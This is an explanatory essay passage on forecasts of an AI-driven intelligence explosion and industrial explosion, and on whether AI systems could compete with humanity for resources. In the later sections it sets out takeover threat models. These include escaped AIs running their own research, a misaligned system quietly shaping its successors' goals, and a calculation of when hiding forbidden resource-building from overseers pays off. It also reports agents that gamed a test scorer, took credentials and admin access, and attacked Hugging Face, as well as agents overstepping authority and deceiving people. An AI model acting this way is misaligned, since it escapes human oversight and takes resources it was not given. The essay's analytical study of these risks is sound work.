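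Hardware could make up for weak returns in software. With c = 0.6 and r = 0.7, progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down. But if each doubling of software quality came with 35% more computing power, the AI workforce would grow fast enough to keep software quality growing at a constant rate. With more computing power than that, the growth rate would rise. The world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is more than enough, but mostly because investors are paying for it. For a feedback loop, AI would have to earn the money for the chips or design better ones.

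*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many industries at once, so that progress in one helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of other research leads within six years to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite. The result is best read as a sign that growth could keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. But it does show that chip design and manufacturing might strengthen the software loop even if AI took over little of either.

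### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to all of science and technology in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that AI models of a given ability get about ten times cheaper to run each year, while the computing power available for running them grows 2.5-fold. The AI population could therefore grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. If these trends last until AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would suddenly start growing at close to the AI rate. They expect this to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

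By the equation above, making progress ten times as fast would require about 46 times as much research labour if c = 0.6. Because ideas get harder to find, keeping up that pace for a decade would require a further 50-fold increase, the same as growth of 4% a year produces in a century. The total is about 2,300 times today's research effort. An AI workforce that grew 25-fold a year would reach that level less than two and a half years after matching the human workforce. If c were only 0.3, the total would be 110,000 times today's effort, but the AI workforce would reach it only about 14 months later.

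So diminishing returns alone weaken the forecast only a little. The bigger doubts are whether the trends will last and whether 25 times as many AIs would do 25 times as much research. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect some slowing. They think the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, and that the combined growth of training hardware and algorithms will average about fivefold a year over the decade, compared with more than tenfold now.

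They also expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly because researchers can reason or run simulations, whereas particle physics and drug development need slow or expensive experiments. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists things that can delay a biology experiment by months before it starts, including approvals for research on people and animals, biosafety checks and agreements to share data. Training a scientist to work independently takes years, and revising a paper for publication can too. AI competitors could skip some of this, since a copied AI researcher needs no training and could share results without peer review. But to sell a drug legally, they would still have to test it on patients and wait for the results.

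### Many copies and one fast researcher

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on coding and analysis and 10 on an experiment that nobody can hurry. If AI does the coding and analysis 100 times as fast, that part takes less than a day, but the project still takes almost 11. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain:

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

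Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. With p = 0.9 and s = 100, the work as a whole goes about 9 times faster. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise that only to 9.9. More copies would not help much either, as with the accounting firm that still had to wait for its human auditors. But if AI could speed up 99% of the work 100-fold, the whole would go about 50 times faster.

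Amdahl's law assumes that every part of the work has to be done and none can replace another. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) allows for cases where this holds less strictly. Its model has three main inputs: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks hold up the rest. For example, a team that can simulate a chemical reaction has a weaker bottleneck than one that has to run it in a laboratory. The bottleneck also matters less if it keeps shrinking. If the share of the work that AI cannot speed up fell from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the largest possible gain would rise from 10-fold to 20-fold and then to 40-fold. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

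Extra copies may also lack the skill that some research needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which is hard to believe. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does with given computing power on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. An algorithm that let a model run on a tenth of the computing power would be like hiring more students. It would help with work that students can do, such as running a known experiment with different settings, but might not bring the next important idea any closer.

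This weakens estimates of r that count every gain in efficiency as a gain in research labour. Acceleration is still possible, because AI progress has also produced more capable models. A developer could use a better algorithm to train a smarter system for the same cost, and that system might do research that its predecessors couldn't, however many of them were run.

### The limits of dividing research

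Even if AI could do every research task well, a larger workforce might not speed up research as the standard model assumes. Phil Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A company can make twice as many chairs by doubling its workers, machines and materials, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful parts, do those parts at the same time, and combine the results.

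Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work on improving any technology at once. He gives the example of engineers trying to improve a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible changes, make them, test them and then try again. An accurate simulator would raise the limit by letting them test many changes in parallel, but inventing the simulator is also a research problem.

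AI research has two limits of this kind. First, training runs and experiments contain steps that depend on earlier ones. If a discovery takes six two-week experiments, each dependent on the one before, it takes twelve weeks whether one researcher works on it or a million do. More chips would allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or shorter experiments would reduce the twelve weeks. The second limit is coordination, because a million researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

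A simplified version of the argument fits into the earlier equation. Suppose again that c = 0.6 and r = 1.2, and that there are always more AI researchers than can usefully work at once. If the number that can usefully work at once doubles whenever software quality doubles, the growth rate still rises by 7% each time. If that number rises by only 87%, the growth rate rises by about 3%. At 78% the growth rate stays constant, and below that progress slows down. Whether growth explodes or stays steady can therefore depend on how quickly this number rises, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping.

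His argument applies only to the number of AI researchers, not to other sources of acceleration. Individual systems could become more intelligent or develop better judgement about which experiments to run. Unlike human researchers, they presumably wouldn't leave to found rival companies. They could also think less alike than they do now. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, but thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than a human team. The limit also doesn't apply to factories that only build more factories of the same design.

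Replacing people with AI might also raise the ceiling a lot at once, because copies of an AI can share code and records immediately and so should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell expects this jump to be large but finite, after which a fast-growing population could reach the new ceiling. Even the jump alone could be enough for AI to outcompete humanity, since AI systems that did research ten times as fast as people would pull further ahead every year even if they never got any faster.

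### Doubts about sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks such forecasts assume far more growth than the evidence supports. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI might approach human intelligence, but not that it would then quickly become many times more intelligent. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says such a claim needs unusually strong evidence. He points to a 1960 model that fitted past population growth well but predicted an infinite population by 2026. The projections he cites have world population levelling off at around 11 billion.

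Thorstad expects AI to follow a similar course mainly because ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so they had to spend vastly more to keep that pace. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would have the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

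The standard model already accounts for rising difficulty through the exponent b, so rising difficulty alone does not refute it. But the model assumes that b stays the same, and Thorstad makes a strong point against that assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers supported the idea of an intelligence explosion by noting how much more Alan Turing achieved in computing than an average person would have. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when there was plenty of easy work to do. Estimates of r have a similar weakness. They come from a few years in which both funding and hardware grew quickly, so they cannot show what r would be after software improved another thousandfold.

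He adds that a single bottleneck could slow the whole process and that chips are running into physical limits. He also says that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, such as in chess and Go ratings and the accuracy of weather forecasts. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he finds implausible.

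Whether a linear gain is small depends on the scale, however. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating improves the player's odds exponentially. AI benchmarks might work the same way if each additional point raised researchers' productivity by a fixed percentage.

Thorstad's criticism is also stronger against an AI that surpasses humans as much as humans surpass mice than against an AI that competes with them. He accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". AI systems that were only modestly better than people, but much cheaper and more numerous, might not need to go further than that to take over most research.

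### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that would continue even if companies added no more people or chips. Such an acceleration could begin while people still did part of the research, and full automation would not guarantee it, because progress could still keep slowing.

In the simple model, doubling software quality doubles the research workforce. Real research also depends on people and on computing power for experiments, neither of which doubles when software quality does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate how much AI capabilities rise when algorithms improve, and how much research productivity rises when capabilities do. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

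They estimate that making algorithms twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points to this score. With r = 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points more than double research productivity, so each point has to raise it by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, so the feedback appears to be too weak for progress to accelerate.

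Each part of this calculation is uncertain, and some of the errors point in opposite directions. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers, which also relied on workers' own estimates, found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. But if software is improving tenfold a year while research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the fourfold gain would exceed.

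The average also hides any recent increase. If, for example, the first eight points made engineers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, each later point would add about 14%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft.

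An acceleration might also stop soon after it began. If software for running calculations on chips already reaches 50% of the best possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Better algorithms might also need more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent methods have helped large models more than small ones, with algorithms for the first stage of training improving about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new algorithms helped only ever larger models, a developer with a fixed number of chips would soon gain little from them. But researchers may have found such algorithms because companies were building larger models, and might have found others if chips had been scarce.

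Forecasts vary as widely as the estimates. In a pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The questions and dates differ, but the laboratories expect faster progress than most outsiders did a year earlier.

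### What AI contributes to research now

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. According to Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than its human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models it had released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI finds these systems worth the computing power, but not how much faster its research has become.

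In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure was 26% in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the figure is accurate, Amdahl's law implies that research as a whole would speed up by only about 35% if Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest went no faster. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the real gain could be larger.

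OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's own measurements, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat, although its models were improving on many other measures.

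Kirgis and colleagues ran one of the few independent tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did similarly on one of the papers. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that writing code and running experiments is no longer the main obstacle, and that the agents lack some of the judgement needed to produce valuable research.

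The companies' own benchmarks fit this description. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI systems generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of software run better, but solve few of the hardest debugging problems. A program can immediately measure whether software has become faster, so an AI can try thousands of changes and keep the best. Nobody can check as easily whether a new research direction is good.

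### What an AI competitor would gain

This unevenness matters for a competition with humanity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could get better at AI research faster and faster without getting much better at running a farm or a hospital. Its makers would have rapidly improving software, and perhaps many mathematical results, but their share of the economy might hardly change. Progress could still spread if, for example, an AI working only on algorithms found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

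An escaped AI population would also struggle to run its own loop of AI improving AI, because the research needs a lot of computing power as well as researchers. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. Escaped AIs on rented servers would have to pay for experiments on a similar scale or fall behind the laboratory they had left.

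A misaligned system that stayed inside the laboratory would have the chips, the data and a reason to do the research. It could influence its successors' goals while appearing to do its job, and the faster the research went, the less time people would have to notice. Its operators could still turn it off, but if the laboratory had rivals, it would lose more progress in each month of a pause than in the month before.

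## How fast an automated industry could grow

However fast AI systems did research, they would still depend on chips and electricity from factories and power stations that people build, own and repair. If people stopped supplying them, their hardware would wear out and they could not add more copies. An AI competitor could escape this dependence only by controlling machines that made everything it needed, including more of these machines.

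In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe how physical output could rise rapidly once automated factories build more automated factories. They think a fast industrial explosion would bring the risk of AI takeover sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure. They expect the industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first, because software can be copied at once, while even a perfect robot would take years to manufacture in the millions.

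### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of an automated industry into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally very small machines, known as nanotechnology, take over production.

While people still do the physical work, they might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow what they do and advise them. The AI could also plan the work of whole factories. None of this requires new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it might raise physical output about tenfold:

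- Advice would make average workers about as productive as the best ones, which doubles output.
- Better planning would make average firms as productive as the top ones, which triples it.
- Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would move into manual work, which doubles it again.

These multiply to twelve, which they round to ten. The threefold gain from better-run firms looks too high. The physicist Damon Binder reports in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of technical posts, that an American plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and that only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could improve, such as management. On those figures, better-run firms would add perhaps 20%, and the total gain would be about fivefold. Doubling the number of manual workers would double output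 only if there were enough machines and materials for them.

In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making robots. Some factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so only the whole system of robots and factories could reproduce itself. An AI competitor would therefore need a large set of factories before it could do without people.

Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology to be faster still because small things are quicker to build. As a rough upper limit on speed, they cite rats, which can double in number in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can do so in days. This is the most speculative part of their argument. Fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made and do not have to build mines or power stations.

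### The first doubling

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in about six years. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots could make more robots without human help, the first doubling would take about a year, even with today's physical technology.

One way to estimate how fast an automated industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they are worth. A factory worth $1 billion that made $1 billion of new equipment a year could replace itself in a year. US manufacturers own buildings and machines worth about twice the value they add each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Building new factories would take extra time, but robots could work through the night, and better management might make the process two to four times as fast. This gives an estimated doubling time of about a year or less.

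The other way is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the productivity would earn $240,000 a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, at enormous expense. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and counting the saved wages of engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

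Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on the factory comparison and call both estimates uncertain. At one point they say the first doublings would probably take "a few years". But the robots' earnings might not have to pay for new robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that such high returns would attract outside investors, so at first the growth in robots would depend only on how fast factories could build them.

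Later doublings would be faster if robots became cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed this pattern and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take if every doubling took a year.

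### The growth rate of an economy with one product

Binder's estimate relies on much more detailed data, but the reasoning is easiest to follow for an economy that makes a single product. Suppose the product serves as raw material, as machinery and as the robots that do all the work. Let a be the amount used up as inputs for each unit of output, b the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and d the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Each unit of output then has to cover a for inputs and bd for replacing worn-out capital. The rest can become new capital, and each extra unit of yearly output requires b of it, so

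growth rate = (1 − a − bd) / b = (1 − a)/b − d

With illustrative values of a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and d = 0.1, the growth rate is 0.73 per year. If growth compounds continuously, output doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.73 = 0.95 years. If production needed twice as much capital (b = 1.2), the growth rate would fall to 0.32 and output would take 2.2 years to double. If people consumed half of what could have become new capital, the growth rate would halve and the doubling time would rise to 1.9 years.

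The formula has no term for the number of workers because an automated economy makes its own. Today, a country that built factories as fast as it could would soon run out of people to staff them. Trammell and Korinek review economic models and find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if machines did no research.

### Binder's estimate from US industry

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies this reasoning to the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. One entry might give the amount of electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium, and another the amount of aluminium used to make a dollar's worth of aircraft. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project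 how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

With hundreds of industries, growth also depends on their relative sizes. Extra steel doesn't help an economy that is short of electricity. Binder therefore uses a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix that lets every industry grow at the same rate, as fast as possible, while supplying what the others need. In this mix, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction almost 20% instead of 5%. Binder adds robots and data centres to do the work of people, but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017.

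The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates that correspond to the following doubling times. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
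| Building delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| Consumption, from a standard model of saving | 36 months | 26 months |

In his article, Binder says that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. This is about twice the time in the second row, so his figure seems to leave out building delays and costlier mining. The 26 months in the last row is a better guide to an economy that also faced both.

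Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth further. Before allowing for delays or consumption, the doubling time would be about 18 months with solar power and 17 with nuclear, compared with 11 for an economy that burned fossil fuels and ran its plants day and night. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, but a reader of the series said this was not nearly enough, and Binder agreed.

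If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise only from 11 months to 18, because robots and chips would still make up a fairly small part of everything the economy had to build. The estimate depends much more on Binder's assumption that robots could do the work at all.

The estimate uses 2017 methods, so it probably understates how fast an economy without workers could grow. Such an economy would not need offices or driver's cabs, and it could build cheaper machines that wore out sooner. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that changes like these could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months without new technology. The paper expresses confidence about leaving out the offices but much less about the other changes, partly because nobody has checked machine by machine how much durability a factory could give up.

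### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines that make other machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. In the model, machinery output doubles within months because it starts so low, while energy output takes longest because power stations need so much capital. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

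During those first years, an AI competitor would still depend heavily on people. Binder expects investors to bid for machinery and construction workers, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom than before it. People could use this time to decide who owns the new factories and who can shut them down.

But a competitor could start such a process without controlling most of the economy. In a simpler calculation, Binder imagines a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and receives some outside investment each year. If that investment is 13% of the country's output, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after about five years. If it is 0.1%, or roughly $30 billion a year in the United States, it takes about twelve years. Investing less than a hundredth as much adds only about seven years because most of the growth comes from the sector's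 own output.

A lack of human customers could slow an automated economy that served people, but it would not restrain an AI competitor that wanted the machines for itself. One reader of the series asked who would buy all the goods, since companies today make things because some person eventually wants them. Another replied that countries could spend without limit on an arms race, or on remaking the world to suit an ideology.

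### Tasks that still need people

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could make world output grow by more than 30% a year. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. At 30%, output doubles in about two years and eight months, so growth could be much slower than Binder estimates and still count as explosive.

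One common objection is that a few tasks might resist automation and hold up everything else. Jones and Tonetti model an economy with such "weak links", in which every task is essential and even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how high that limit might be. Suppose people still have to do a fraction f of all tasks, AI does the others almost without limit, and everyone whose job has disappeared moves into the remaining work. Output then rises by a factor of

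f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that is further below zero the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Erdil and Besiroglu regard ρ = −2 as pessimistic. At that value, output rises 89-fold if people still do 5% of tasks, 32-fold if they do 10%, and eightfold if they do 25%. Binder says that if people did one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is what the formula gives if more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another at all.

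Both calculations assume that people can easily move into the remaining work. If the last tasks required experienced chip engineers, for example, unemployed drivers would not help much, and growth would slow sooner. Such tasks would also give people some power over an AI competitor, because its factories would stop if nobody agreed to do them. But the competitor would need only enough of the qualified people to agree, and it could afford to pay them very well.

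### Distrust and regulation

Misalignment could itself slow growth if firms did not trust AI systems enough to use them without supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as another way some tasks could be left to people. They think it could prevent explosive growth if it affected a quarter of all tasks and those tasks were very hard to replace, but they consider this unlikely. Misalignment would slow growth in this way only if people noticed it in time.

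Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Britain banned the export of some textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until the government gave up in the 1840s. Binder adds that competition between states and between countries would undermine a ban, much as it undermines regulation in Critch's story.

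These are arguments against a complete ban on automation, which would greatly slow a country's growth. Requiring every automated factory to have a human owner who could shut it down would slow growth much less, so governments would have less reason to abandon the rule. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule about software, because factories need land and a grid connection and are hard to hide. However, owners might be as reluctant to shut them down as the owner of the automated haulage company was.

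### Energy, materials and chips

Growth on Earth must eventually run into physical limits. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before energy or land stopped it. If output doubled every year, a hundredfold increase would take less than seven years. So these limits would come too late to prevent explosive growth, though competition for farmland could begin well before growth reached them.

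Metals seem less of a problem. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy ten times as large as today's would have to use ore with only 0.15% copper, which would take over three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in most electrical equipment, though the parts would be bulkier. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the reserves.

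Electricity production would then limit how fast the economy could grow. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a power industry using today's solar panels would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, far longer than any other major industry. Manufacturers build panels to last about 25 years, but an economy that doubled every few months would do better with flimsy ones that lasted a single year. He estimates that a solar power system of this kind could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so the estimate is a better guide to what physics might allow than to what a company could soon build.

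Other readers of the series thought advanced computer chips might be a tighter limit, because the industry that makes them is very complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital an economy needs, but acknowledged that he had not looked into this in detail and that his data might obscure the problem by counting chipmaking as part of a larger industry. A chip shortage would hurt an AI competitor more than his answer suggests, since the number of chips determines how many copies of itself it can run.

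### The time it takes to build

Most large factories take between one and two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. These delays become more important as growth speeds up. In a simple version of Binder's model, the growth rate g satisfies

g × e^(g × delay) = growth rate without any delay

If new capital comes into use half a year after the economy commits the materials, an economy that would otherwise double every 10.5 months would double every 14. A four-month doubling time would become about seven months, and a one-month doubling time would become more than three. Better machines would therefore speed up growth less and less unless construction also got faster. Robots could shorten construction by working at night, but concrete would still need time to set.

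Erdil and Besiroglu do not think such delays would keep growth below 30% a year. They point out that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so 30% growth would require investment to adjust about twice as fast as it did there. Doubling output every year would exceed any country's past growth by much more.

### Robots in 2026

So far, the number of robots is growing at an ordinary pace. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The total in operation rose by 9% to 5 million, a rate at which it would double in about eight years. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

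The industry expects gradual growth. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*, a Romanian news report on the same figures, gives the federation's forecast as 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year. This is compatible with Binder's estimate, which begins only when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do.

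The more flexible humanoid robots are still rare. In 2025, Davidson and Hadshar estimated that fewer than 100,000 had ever been made. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500 and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. By his calculation, a $30,000 robot that did $30 worth of work an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. A $100,000 robot that worked at half a person's speed and stood idle half the time would take about a year and a half. Epoch AI has estimated that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, but only if demand rose very sharply.

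Cheap robots won't matter much if they lack the necessary skills. Binder says today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is far from building and repairing a factory. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in general-purpose robotics one of the more convincing reasons to doubt explosive growth, though they still think it unlikely to prevent that growth.

Binder expects AI to close the gap because he thinks robots mainly lack good control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. An AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, so he thinks it could operate such machines too.

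The history of remote control also suggests that robot hands and sensors still need to improve. Binder says remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. If a skilled operator could make a robot do ordinary manual work as well as someone on the spot, firms in rich countries could have hired operators in poor ones to run their factories. Few have done so, though this may partly reflect the cost of the machines and delays in the connection. Capable AI might design better hands and sensors quickly, but it would have to test them on real objects, and people would have to build the first few million.

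## Whether AI systems could compete on their own account

Fast research and automated factories would enrich whoever controlled them, and today that is always a person, a company or a government. They would make AI systems rivals to humanity only if the gains served the systems' own goals. For that, an AI would need goals that outlast a single task, a way to keep money and machines, and copies that work together. It would eventually also need a supply of electricity, chips and repairs that people could not cut off.

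### Why many goals lead to seeking resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. For example, a system built to cure a disease and one built to make paperclips could both benefit from more money and computers. Nick Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate, or "instrumental", goals. If the argument is right, an AI system could compete with humans for resources even if nobody designed it to seek them.

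The further ahead an AI's goal reaches, the more reason it has to acquire resources. Suppose an AI can make 100 paperclips a year with one machine, or spend its first year building a second machine and then make 200 a year. Over T years, it makes 100T paperclips if it starts work immediately and 200(T − 1) if it builds the second machine first, so building first yields more paperclips only if T is greater than two. An AI that has to fill an order by next month therefore has no use for a second machine, but one that wants as many paperclips as possible in fifty years would make almost twice as many by building it, and could make far more by building additional machines.

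The AI would also have to weigh the risk of being caught. Suppose building the second machine is forbidden, and overseers who notice will switch the AI off before it makes anything. Then even over fifty years, building is worthwhile for the AI only if the chance of being noticed is below 49%. That threshold would be higher if the AI could go on to build hundreds of machines, because it would have more to gain.

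The argument also assumes that an AI consistently pursues some goal, which is not obvious for language models. Developers train them on thousands of separate tasks. A model might learn habits that help on most of these tasks, such as persistence or eagerness to please, without pursuing any single goal across all of them.

### Do today's systems have lasting goals?

In July 2026, AI agents gathered resources that nobody had given them. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and hundreds ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of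 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

While trying to get a passing score on a test, the agents obtained login details, outside computing power and administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. This is roughly what Omohundro's argument predicts, since they sought access and computing power for a goal that had nothing to do with wealth. But the investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It therefore leaves open whether they had any aim they would have carried into a different task.

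Two details suggest that an aim might persist even though each agent is short-lived. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined partly because of what METR calls a general inclination to help their "peers". Since this inclination appeared in many separate runs, it presumably came from training. Good notes can also keep a project going after the agents that started it have stopped. The agent that started the group's main message board passed its research to a newer agent with the same task, which then organised much of the work.

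There is less evidence about ordinary use. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-written summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report, says that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in the systems it had deployed. However, in 25 of the 44 incidents it counts, an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. The findings cover agents from February and March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and companies might miss a goal that a system had reason to hide. Overall, the evidence shows that agents are willing to break rules to finish a task, but not that they have plans of their own beyond it.

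### What an AI could own

An AI cannot currently legally own anything, so whatever it earns belongs to the person or company that runs it.

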